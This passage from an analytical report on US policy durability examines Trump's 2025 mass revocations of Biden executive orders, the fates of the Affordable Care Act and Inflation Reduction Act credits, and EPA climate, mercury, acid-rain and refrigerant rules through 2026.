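Foster's case study is a policy that survived without a statute. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors in a series of memos not to spend resources enforcing federal cannabis law where states had legalized the drug. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalization and rescinded the memos in January 2018. Two years later, prosecutors had not visibly resumed enforcement, which Foster attributes to the cannabis industry's growing power. A count of formal revocations would list this policy as ended and the flood regulation as still in force in 2025, when FEMA had stopped applying it.

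### The revocations of 2025

Most of this research ends before Trump's second term, when revocation became much more common. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, including his 2023 order on AI. The count comes from the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which extended the list that March. Before 2017, no president since Truman had reversed more than eight orders in his first 30 days.

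The Washington Times (2026) counted 18 more rescissions in the March order. By its tally, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders after one year, or 64 percent (the newspaper printed 62). *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how Congress and the public constrain presidents, gives figures for three earlier changes of party.

| New president | Predecessor's executive orders revoked in the first year |
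|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 25 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 104 |

Obama issued 276 orders over two terms, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders this year* (2025). Trump therefore revoked about 4 percent of Obama's orders in his first year, and eight years later he revoked 64 percent of Biden's. The two counts come from different sources, but no plausible difference in method would explain a gap that large.

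The table omits Biden because the available figures don't show how many of Trump's orders he revoked. Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024) reports that Biden signed 42 orders in his first 100 days and that 21 of them directly aimed to revoke Trump's actions, but one order can revoke several others. The figures do suggest that the increase had begun by 2021.

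Some of the 2025 revocations undid earlier revocations. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Executive Order Tracker* describes an order on reducing regulation that Trump signed in January 2017. Biden revoked it on his first day in office, and Trump rescinded Biden's revocation in 2025. Each reversal of the same policy adds to the total, so the number of revocations can grow faster than the number of policies in dispute.

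It is unclear how much the 2025 revocations should change expectations about the next transition. The historian Craig Shirley told The Washington Times that Trump had gone much further against Biden than against Obama because the two men disliked each other. John Feehery, a political strategist, said that Trump was simply carrying out his campaign promises. If Shirley is right, another Republican might have kept more of Biden's orders. But presidents of both parties now have a recent precedent for mass revocation, and the next president will have many orders to consider revoking. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 orders from Trump between January 2025 and 22 October 2026.

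Biden's statutes survived better than his executive orders. A year into Trump's term, the infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, were both intact. Ragusa had given the CHIPS Act a good chance of surviving because companies stood to lose billions and Republicans disagreed among themselves about industrial subsidies. The Washington Times reported, however, that Trump's 2025 tax law reversed parts of Biden's domestic legislation.

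### Which policies go back and forth

None of these counts measures political coding directly, because they show which party held office, not whether people associated a particular order, agency or law with that party. Many executive orders deal with routine administration that few voters have heard of, and including them lowers the average. If nine orders in ten were unaffected by a change of party, an average increase of 4.5 points could come from a 45-point increase in the remaining tenth. The real split is unknown, but the average is a poor guide to the risk to a strongly coded safeguard.

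Laine's *Left, Right, Left*, a 2026 University of Virginia dissertation, addresses the question more directly. It covers 8,304 executive orders and presidential memoranda from 1945 to 2025 and separates "principled" issues, which concern values and identity, from "pragmatic" ones, which concern practical problems. Since 1995, presidents have increasingly aimed their reversals at principled issues. A standard example is the ban on US funding for foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion. Reagan introduced it, and for decades afterward every Democratic president rescinded it and every Republican who succeeded a Democrat reinstated it.

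In Laine's surveys, partisans also punished a loss on these issues more than they rewarded an equivalent win. That could give a coded safeguard determined defenders, even as it makes the safeguard an attractive target for the other side.

The strongest predictors of reversal were a policy's age, its visibility and its past reversals. Being reversed may itself make a policy partisan, so that each side feels obliged to restore its own version. Or past reversals may only identify the policies that the parties disagreed about all along. The flood standard shows why these explanations are difficult to separate. Presidents changed course on it in 2017, 2021 and 2025, even though a formula for floor heights looks pragmatic, and its costs to builders were in dispute throughout.

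## When does one party's attachment make a policy harder to remove?

A policy can create supporters it didn't have when it passed. EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) gives the example of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. No major organization represented the elderly before Medicare. AARP then won millions of members by offering them cheap insurance to supplement Medicare, and grew into one of the country's most powerful lobbying groups. This process, called policy feedback, can also work through the investments and habits that a policy creates.

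Feedback should be strongest when someone threatens to take a benefit away, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain (loss aversion). When the Reagan administration proposed cuts to Social Security, retirees organized against them and support for the program grew. But the parties were less polarized in the early 1980s, so that episode is a poor guide to a benefit that half the country sees as the other party's project.

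A party attached to a policy can defend it with votes, money and campaign messages, but the losing party can use the same tools against it. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite David Mayhew's observation that a party that loses in Congress and stays angry may want to keep the conflict going.

### Why some policies never build support

Some policies spread their benefits too thinly to win strong support. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate aid on a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible, with no increase in total funding. Patashnik and Zelizer write that no constituency was enthusiastic about keeping the program, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later.

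Benefits can also arrive too late. Workers began paying the Social Security tax in 1937, but the original law delayed retirement benefits until 1942. In 1939 a Democratic Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, and in 1950 it strengthened the program again. These changes lasted because Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, accepted the program when he became president. Social Security, the standard example of entrenchment, became secure partly by losing its political coding.

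A policy that starts with broad support can still be repealed. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, with richer retirees paying up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every retiree would owe the full $800. Support collapsed even among the poorer retirees who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

### The Affordable Care Act under threat

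The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 passed without any Republican votes. It subsidized private health insurance, expanded Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), and stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill. The House voted more than 50 times to end it while Barack Obama was president and could veto a repeal. After the 2016 election, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and in 2017 the Senate came within one vote of removing critical parts of the law.

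In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2023) followed the same people before and after this threat. They surveyed 1,200 adults in 2010, including 200 extra people from low-income households, and surveyed them again in 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Participants rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavorable) to 9 (strongly favorable). The researchers then estimated how much support changed in 2018, accounting for each person's earlier rating, party, income and experience of the law.

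Support was about 0.4 points higher in 2018 than those factors would predict. Republicans moved most, with the predicted score for a strong Republican rising from about 3 in the earlier surveys to about 4, while strong Democrats stayed at around 6. The estimates imply that the gap between the strongest partisans shrank by about a fifth. Support also rose about 0.65 points more among people with household incomes under $35,000 than among others.

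People who said the law had done nothing for their own access to care also came to view it more favorably, and their views shifted more than those of people it had helped a great deal. The threat also changed how important people said health care would be to their vote. On a five-point scale, its importance fell by roughly half a point among strong Republicans and rose by slightly less among strong Democrats.

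A score of 4 is still unfavorable, so strong Republicans had become less hostile to the law without coming to support it. It is also hard to be sure that the threat caused this change, because it affected everyone at once and left no unthreatened group for comparison. The study instead treats 2018 as the year of the threat. Mettler and colleagues found no similar shift in attitudes toward Social Security spending or immigration, which suggests that the change was not part of a general shift in mood. But by then Obama had left office and Congress had ended the ACA's requirement that individuals buy insurance. Either change could have softened Republican opinion even if Republicans did not fear losing benefits.

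Receiving benefits seems to have a smaller effect on opinion. In *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, Sances and Clinton used nearly 300,000 survey responses to study the uneven expansion of Medicaid. Expansion raised favorable opinion of the ACA by 1.5 percentage points and lowered support for repeal by 2.2 points. Those averages include many people who never used Medicaid, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

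A later fight over the ACA had the opposite result. In 2021 Democrats temporarily increased the law's insurance subsidies, apparently expecting that people who had them would demand their renewal. In a November 2025 survey by KFF, a health-policy research organization, 84 percent of people with ACA marketplace insurance, and 72 percent of the Republicans among them, wanted Congress to extend the larger subsidies. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that Democrats shut down the government for 43 days to try to get an extension, but failed. The larger subsidies expired at the end of 2025, and KFF (2026) estimated that enrollment could fall from 22.3 million to about 17.5 million.

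Republicans needed a majority to act in 2017, but in 2025 they only had to do nothing. When a policy has an expiry date, its defenders have to find the votes to keep it, and its popularity may not be enough. They can still punish the other side afterward. By May 2026 Democrats were campaigning on the lost coverage, according to Axios' *Health program cuts hit home, fueling blame game* (2026). After the November elections they were poised to control both chambers of Congress, as Appleby (2026) reported in *Big Win Sets Up Democrats To Intensify Probe of Trump's Obamacare Purge*. Many other issues affected those elections, and winning them doesn't restore the coverage people lost in January.

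### The clean-energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) of 2022 also passed with no Republican votes. It offered tax credits for clean electricity and for factories making products such as batteries and solar panels. Its designers hoped the resulting jobs would win supporters in Republican areas. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* estimates that 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to Republican-held districts.

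Many observers expected this to protect the Inflation Reduction Act. Brookings reported that 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker in August 2024 to spare the law's energy credits. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal. An analyst at the consulting firm Capstone told Semafor in February 2025 that most of the credits would be safe.

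That July, Republicans cut the subsidies back sharply in a large budget law. CSIS describes the result as essentially a full repeal for wind and solar power. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the subsidies, complained that Congress had kept much of the framework. The first House proposal gave projects 60 days to start construction, while the final law gave wind and solar projects a year. The investments may have helped extend the deadline, though they didn't save the policy.

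*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) offers one explanation, based on a 2024 survey of 5,026 adults. It compared people in the same state who lived at different distances from new projects. Those living nearest were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. The study could have missed a small effect on credit, but it rules out one larger than about 7 points. Nationally, 41 percent of respondents considered Joe Biden responsible for new clean-energy projects, and 49 percent considered their governor responsible.

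The public statements about 327 manufacturing projects help explain this. Governors commented more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies mostly thanked governors and local officials, perhaps to avoid looking partisan. The researchers suspect that the White House held back because it feared polarizing projects in Republican states. If so, not linking the factories to a party may have helped them get built but left voters with little reason to defend the law.

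The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* found no gain for Democrats in the 2024 presidential vote in counties that received new clean-energy factories. Its researchers also interviewed people near two Ford battery plants in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but thought the plants would go ahead without federal incentives because the companies had already spent so much. Many of the future workers hadn't been hired yet, but neighbors who disliked the Michigan plant already voted there, and three opponents of the plant won a township primary in August 2024. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

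| | Affordable Care Act, 2017 | IRA clean-energy credits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican votes at passage | None | None |
| Who stood to lose | Patients already using the coverage, plus hospitals and insurers | Companies, and workers who often hadn't been hired |
| Age when threatened | About 7 years, with the main benefits in place for 3 | Under 3 years |
| Votes needed for repeal | Simple majority | Simple majority |
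| Republican senators | 52, of whom 3 voted no | 53, of whom 3 voted no |
| Other contents of the bill | Mostly health care | Tax cuts and much of the president's agenda |

Both times, Republicans used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, so the number of votes needed for repeal can't explain the different outcomes. The same number of Republican senators opposed each bill, but in 2025 the party had one more seat, which allowed the vice president to break a tie. The 2025 bill also made the credits harder to defend, because a Republican who wanted to save them had to vote against the party's tax cuts as well.

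Who benefited from each law and how long its benefits had been running probably mattered too, but two cases aren't enough to show how much. The ACA's beneficiaries could identify what they would lose, and its main benefits had been running for three years. More time might not have helped the IRA as much, because people who noticed the projects still didn't connect them with the law. Even people who receive a benefit directly may not change their politics. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes*, which followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, found that getting solar panels did not change people's party identification or trust in government.

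### When the benefit is that nothing happened

Safeguards have a harder time building support than either law. A builder who raises a home's floor by two feet knows exactly what the extra height cost, but the family living there may never learn that it kept their home from flooding. In most years there is no flood.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with election results. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarizes a 2022 study, argues that politicians underestimate public support for preparation. Both could be right, because people may want preparation but be unable to tell which officials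 provided it, much as people near new factories didn't know whom to credit.

When the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, six in ten Republican voters supported stricter rules for banks. But the law's main benefit is preventing another crash, which Patashnik and Zelizer consider too diffuse and distant a benefit for voters to rely on. In early 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rule-writing deadlines that had passed, while Republicans in Congress refused to increase the regulators' budgets significantly. A law can be weakened in this way without a repeal vote that might alarm the public.

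Mettler and colleagues doubt that many policies would get the response the ACA did. Organized interests usually weaken regulations quietly, and few policies affect basic needs so directly or stay in the headlines for so long. The ACA's ban on refusing sick customers is a safeguard too, but people with chronic illnesses know that they need it. The rise in support among people who saw no personal benefit is more encouraging, since it suggests that some will defend protections they haven't used. They probably have to hear about the threat first and be able to imagine the harm.

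### Firms, insurers and states as defenders

Organizations that deal with a safeguard every day may defend it even when the public doesn't actively support it. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that reforms with diffuse benefits can last if they force firms to reorganize in ways that are costly to reverse, or provide income for firms that deliver services. Airline deregulation forced this kind of reorganization. Airlines that couldn't adapt merged or failed, and the survivors had built their businesses around the new system.

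Firms may also support a rule that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Patashnik argued in Washington Monthly before the 2020 election that limits on methane could divide the oil and gas industry, because some companies emit much less than others. But a firm's interest in a rule may not match the public's. By 2013, banks had spent heavily on complying with Dodd-Frank, and they appeared to want a weaker version with enough oversight to give them political cover.

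Money already spent can also make people complacent. Local leaders near the Ford plants saw little need to defend the credits because they thought the investment was safe. High outcome immutability can thus protect a policy's past results while weakening the case for keeping the policy. Strong political coding may make this worse, because a company that profits from a safeguard may not speak up for it if doing so means taking a political side.

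Insurers and hospitals had a more continuous interest in the ACA because it brought them paying customers every year. Hospitals pressed Republican governors to accept the Medicaid expansion, and some who had refused it changed their minds. An insurer that pays for flood damage or industrial accidents has a similar reason to want prevention, but it can also raise its prices or stop offering coverage.

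States can replace part of what the federal government withdraws, as some have tried to do by forming vaccine alliances. After the larger ACA subsidies expired, some states offered their own financial help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that states running their own insurance marketplaces kept a larger share of their enrollees than states using the federal one. Those states may have differed in other ways, including how strongly their governments supported the ACA. Because state help depends on where someone lives, a strongly coded safeguard may survive mainly in states governed by the party that supports it.

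## How have environmental safeguards fared?

Power plants are the country's second-largest source of greenhouse gases, according to ABC News' *What to know as EPA announces repeal of power plant emissions limits* (2026). The federal government has set limits on carbon dioxide from existing plants three times since 2015, but no plant has had to comply with any of them. A limit on mercury from many of the same plants has applied for more than a decade. The Obama administration wrote both the mercury limit and the first of the carbon limits, so the party behind a rule can't fully explain what happens to it.

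### Three carbon rules in eleven years

Barack Obama's EPA finished the Clean Power Plan in August 2015. The agency issued it under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which requires emission limits to be based on the best system of emission reduction that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In earlier rules, that system had usually been equipment or a practice at the plant. The Clean Power Plan also counted *generation shifting*, or running coal plants less and gas, wind and solar plants more. The EPA expected the plan to bring the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030.

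West Virginia and other states sued, along with coal companies and some utilities. They argued that Congress had never authorized the EPA to reorganize the country's electricity supply. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four, before any lower court had ruled on it.

Donald Trump's EPA replaced the Clean Power Plan in June 2019 with the Affordable Clean Energy rule. The new rule called for efficiency improvements at coal plants and excluded fuel switching, as RTO Insider's *EPA Finalizes CPP Replacement* reported. The EPA expected it to cut the industry's emissions by less than 1 percent. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office.

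Biden's EPA had no plans to revive the Clean Power Plan, but the Supreme Court still took up the case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held 6–3 that section 111 did not allow limits based on generation shifting. The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

By then the power industry had already met the Clean Power Plan's target. Its emissions were about a third below the 2005 level in 2019, eleven years early, mainly because cheap gas and renewable power had displaced coal. Companies were responding to prices rather than to the rule, which had never taken effect, so the safeguard did not survive in practice. But because emissions fell anyway, losing the plan probably changed them very little.

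The rule that Biden's EPA issued in April 2024 avoided generation shifting and relied mostly on carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that it can be stored underground. Starting in 2032, coal plants scheduled to run beyond 2038 and new gas plants that run most of the time would have to capture 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Coal plants closing by the end of 2038 could instead burn some gas alongside the coal. The EPA predicted that the rule would prevent 1.38 billion metric tons of emissions by 2047. Opponents again asked the Supreme Court to suspend the rule, and the court refused in October 2024.

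The Iowa Attorney General (2025) set out the opponents' legal case in an August 2025 letter to the EPA, arguing that carbon capture costs too much and has not been adequately demonstrated, and that burning gas in coal plants is a form of generation shifting. CATF and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, replied that the EPA had been right to find 90 percent capture adequately demonstrated, and that the agency's repeal proposal did not question the transport and storage of the captured carbon dioxide. Opponents can point to the fact that only a handful of coal plants anywhere have captured carbon on a commercial scale, and that the best known, Boundary Dam in Canada, has often fallen short of 90 percent. But the law requires only that the technology be "adequately demonstrated", which is a lower bar than widespread use.

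In June 2025 the EPA (2025) proposed two ways of repealing the rule. The broad option was to find that power plants' greenhouse gases do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would remove the basis for regulating those emissions. The narrow option was to repeal the limits for existing plants and the standards that depended on carbon capture. The agency had planned to finish by December 2025, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*, but it finished on 14 September 2026, when it chose the narrow option. That day it also proposed repealing all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants.

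The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, had publicly supported ending the standards based on carbon capture, as the final repeal did (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*).

The EPA said in June 2025 that its proposed repeal would save the power sector $19 billion over two decades. In September 2026, an EPA (2026) fact sheet put the savings from the final repeal at up to $310 billion, but that figure also includes cheaper electricity for homes and businesses and tax credits the government would no longer pay. The EPA had done no new modeling for the proposal. E&E News' *EPA's power plant repeal could leave some rules in place* noted that this was a possible legal weakness, but that adding substantial new analysis in the final rule would invite complaints that the public had no chance to comment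 on it.

Health and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). On 1 October, a coalition of 25 states, counties and cities led by New York also sued. It argues that the EPA ignored reasonable alternatives and the harm to health and the climate (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Rollback Faces State-City Lawsuit*).

In June 2026, although repeal was widely expected, many states were still writing the federal carbon limits into permits for new gas plants, according to a news report excerpted by the law firm Bracewell (2026). Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm, said everyone knew that the repeal might fail in court or that a future EPA might regulate aggressively. A gas plant can run for decades, so its owners have to plan for several future administrations.

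### The endangerment finding

Most federal climate regulation depends on a determination the EPA made in December 2009. Two years earlier, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA therefore had to decide whether emissions from new cars contribute to pollution that endangers public health or welfare. It decided that they do, and this *endangerment finding* obliged it to regulate those emissions. The first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed in 2010. The EPA later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities, as Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program explains.

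The EPA's endangerment finding remained in effect for sixteen years. A federal appeals court rejected industry's challenges in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to overturn that ruling in 2013, according to Earthjustice's *Upholding EPA's Global Warming Endangerment Finding*. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both rejected opponents' petitions to withdraw the finding, according to EDF, an environmental group that defended the finding in court.

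Trump's second administration rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, together with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the move immediately affected only vehicles, but was also meant to impede other greenhouse gas regulation under the act.

The EPA's main argument is that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also argues that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. That argument would rule out regulating almost any source, because few sources are large compared with global emissions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, saying that agencies usually deal with large problems a piece at a time.

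Challengers also object that the public never saw the modeling behind the EPA's claim of futility, and in April 2026 they petitioned the agency to reopen comments, according to Earthjustice's *Defending EPA's Endangerment Finding and Vehicle Emissions Standards*. The EPA's proposal had relied on a report that questioned established climate science. The agency left the report out of the final rule after scientists attacked it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead*. The final rule therefore depends more on legal interpretation than the proposal did.

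Seventeen health and environmental organizations filed the first lawsuit on 18 February. Democratic-led states filed their own, while 25 states, including West Virginia and Kentucky, asked to join on the EPA's side. Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) records that on 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal during the case or to pause the case while the EPA considered the petitions to reopen comments. By late November the court had not ruled on whether the repeal was lawful, so the repeal remained in force.

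The outcome could bind later presidents. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If the courts decide that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover climate change, a Democratic EPA could not read it differently in 2029, and only Congress could restore the authority. If they reject the EPA's reading, a later Republican administration would find it very hard to use that reading again. Holmstead said, in comments that Bracewell (2026) reposted, that Trump officials have made fairly clear they want the Supreme Court to hear the case. He thought an early win in the appeals court might therefore be the worst result for them, presumably because the justices would then be less likely to take the case, leaving the larger question open for the next administration.

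The government has taken a different position in a case brought by Boulder, Colorado, which is suing oil companies in state court over damage from climate change. The Justice Department sided with the companies in the Supreme Court, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA, rather than states and cities, the main regulator of greenhouse gases. In a footnote, it noted that the EPA had not repealed the finding for power plants. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) suggested in August that the administration was holding back the power-plant repeal until after the argument on 5 October. The EPA released it three weeks before the argument, but only as a proposal to rescind the finding, so the footnote was still accurate when the court heard the case.

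A business might want to keep a climate safeguard it dislikes because the safeguard can protect it from lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit over power companies' emissions because Congress had given the EPA authority to regulate them. A company that helps end that authority may lose this defense.

### Mercury controls that were already running

The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which Obama's EPA issued in December 2011, limit mercury, acid gases and toxic metals from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Mercury builds up in fish and can harm the developing brains of children whose mothers eat them. The EPA put the cost at $9.6 billion a year, making the rule one of its most expensive. It estimated benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from reducing fine soot, which the same equipment also captures. For the mercury reductions, it could put a dollar value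 on only a few million in benefits.

Opponents called this a misuse of side benefits. In June 2015 the Supreme Court accepted their other argument, that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate these plants at all. But most plants had faced a compliance deadline that April and had already installed the equipment or closed. A lower court left the standards in place while the EPA redid its analysis. When states asked the Supreme Court to suspend the Clean Power Plan a few months later, they cited the mercury case as a reason not to wait. The EPA had said publicly that most plants were already complying, and the states feared that they would again win too late.

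The first Trump administration reopened the mercury rule for power plants in 2018. That July the Edison Electric Institute joined other utility groups and labor unions in asking the EPA to leave the limits alone. They said companies had spent more than $18 billion on compliance and cut mercury emissions by nearly 90 percent over a decade. Many utilities were still recovering that money through customers' bills, and state regulators might have questioned the charges if the law no longer required the pollution controls. In 2020 the EPA withdrew its conclusion that regulating the plants was "appropriate and necessary", but kept the limits. Biden's EPA restored the conclusion in 2023.

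Power plants emitted 86 percent less mercury in 2017 than in 2010. Some coal plants closed for reasons other than the standards, so the standards account for only part of that decline.

In 2024 Biden's EPA tightened the rule. It cut the limit for soot, a proxy for toxic metals, by two-thirds and required plants to monitor soot continuously. It also lowered the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units of heat. The new limits were due to apply from 2027. In April 2025 Trump exempted dozens of plants from them for two years, and in February 2026 the EPA repealed them.

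An EPA press release (2026) announced a further reversal of "Democrats' War on Beautiful Clean Coal", but the repeal only returned plants to the limits set in 2012 under the Obama administration. Those limits had prompted the industry to install scrubbers and carbon-injection systems on a large scale, according to the compliance firm Certrec's *EPA Rolls Back 2024 Mats Updates*. Lee Zeldin, Trump's EPA administrator, called the 2012 requirements "highly effective and robust", according to Courthouse News Service's *EPA slashes Biden-era air pollution limits* (2026).

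The 2024 amendments were also easier to attack on cost. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the EPA had estimated they would cost companies $860 million between 2028 and 2037 and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. The estimate left out the benefits of reducing toxic metals, which the agency couldn't put a dollar value on. A lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice replied that many plants already met the tighter limits, so the repeal rewarded the few that had refused to clean up. If so, the repeal also changed little, and the EPA predicted that it would add about seven tons of toxic pollutants other than mercury in 2028.

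### Acid rain and refrigerants

Congress wrote some environmental limits into statute. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which George H. W. Bush signed, set up a market to reduce acid rain. Sulfur dioxide from coal plants was the main cause, and the law capped it at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Plants received allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to a plant with higher costs. Continuous monitors recorded smokestack emissions, and plants that exceeded their allowances paid an automatic fine.

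Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Allowances usually cost between $100 and $200 in the late 1990s, far less than industry had predicted, partly because railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal cheaper to ship. By 2012, other rules and cheap natural gas had pushed emissions so far below the cap that an allowance sold for less than a dollar. No president has seriously tried to end the program, but by 2012 ending it would have saved hardly anyone money.

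Emissions trading, the central idea of the sulfur program, later became coded as Democratic. In 2008 both major presidential candidates supported trading carbon allowances in the same way. The following year, a Democratic bill to do this passed the House with only eight Republican votes, and opponents renamed the idea "cap and tax". The bill died in the Senate. The sulfur program, which a Republican president had signed into law, did not take on the same coding.

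The limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a closer comparison with the carbon rules, because they also exist to slow climate change. These refrigerants can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act cuts their production and import by 85 percent in steps through 2036. Trump signed it in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, had sponsored it.

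Industry lobbied for the AIM Act because American chemical companies had developed substitutes and wanted a market for them, and air conditioner makers preferred one national schedule to different rules in each state. Supporters could present the act as a manufacturing bill. In 2022 the Senate approved a treaty with a similar schedule by 69 votes to 27.

The second Trump administration has tried to loosen a 2023 regulation under the act, which set deadlines for switching to new refrigerants in particular kinds of equipment. In autumn 2025 the EPA proposed to let supermarkets use refrigerants that are stronger greenhouse gases for several more years, and to drop a deadline for installing older home air conditioners already in stock. The agency said this would lower costs for businesses and families. But the EPA can't change the limits Congress set, which shrink the total supply of these refrigerants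 over time. If more equipment keeps using them while the supply falls, their price is likely to rise. Manufacturers that have already redesigned their products gain nothing from the delay.

### How far cost and law explain the outcomes

| Safeguard | Legal form | Regulated industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon limits for existing power plants | Agency rules | Mostly opposed carbon capture | Never applied |
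| Mercury limits of 2011 | Agency rule | Sued, then asked to keep them | In force |
| Mercury amendments of 2024 | Agency rule | Many plants already complied | Repealed before they applied |
| Acid-rain trading | Statute | Adapted cheaply | In force |
| HFC phase-down | Statute, with agency rules | Lobbied for it | Schedule in force, EPA proposed looser equipment rules |

Most of the outcomes in this table could have been predicted without knowing anything about either party. The carbon rules were expensive, needed equipment that hardly any plant had, and relied on a broad reading of an old provision of the law. The safeguards that lasted were either statutes or rules that companies had already paid to meet. The two mercury rules are especially useful for comparison because Democratic administrations issued both under the same section of the Clean Air Act, and the second Trump administration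 acted on both. It kept the limits that plants had already spent billions to meet and repealed the ones that plants did not yet have to meet.

A firm legal basis can also protect a safeguard that an administration wants to remove. In 2024 Biden's EPA tightened the national limit on fine soot in the air. The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to strike it down, and the court refused in June 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. The Clean Air Act requires that these limits protect health, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting them.

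The endangerment finding also suggests that political coding alone isn't enough to get a safeguard repealed. The parties in Congress were already far apart on the environment by 2013, yet Trump's first EPA left the finding in place. The main change between then and the 2026 repeal was in the law. The law firm Jones Day (2026) names *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* among the court decisions behind the repeal. Before those rulings, an attempt to withdraw the finding would probably have failed in court.

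But politics also influences the law. All five justices who suspended the Clean Power Plan were Republican appointees, as were all six in the *West Virginia* majority. If presidents choose judges partly for their views on regulation, partisanship can weaken a safeguard's legal basis years before anyone repeals it.

Cost also doesn't explain everything the EPA did in September 2026. It estimated that repealing the remaining power-plant standards would save $370 million over 20 years, compared with up to $310 billion for the part of the repeal it had just finalized. Most of the remaining standards only require new or rebuilt plants to be reasonably efficient. The agency's stated reason for removing them is that it has no authority to regulate power plants' emissions to protect the climate. That could be a sincere view of the law, although the Justice Department's argument in the Boulder case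 is hard to reconcile with it. An administration that wanted to stop the other party from regulating later could also be expected to give this reason. The fact sheet calls the 2024 rule "another notch in the Democrats' war on America's natural resources", which is unusually partisan language for a technical document.

### A light-bulb standard that changed sides

The efficiency standard for light bulbs comes closer to isolating the effect of political coding, because its political meaning changed while the statute stayed the same. George W. Bush signed it in December 2007 as part of an energy law that passed both chambers by large margins. Representatives Fred Upton, a Michigan Republican, and Jane Harman, a California Democrat, had written the provision together. It required common bulbs to use at least 25 percent less energy, starting with 100-watt bulbs in 2012 and reaching 40-watt bulbs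 in 2014. Traditional incandescent bulbs couldn't meet the standard, but halogen, fluorescent and LED bulbs could.

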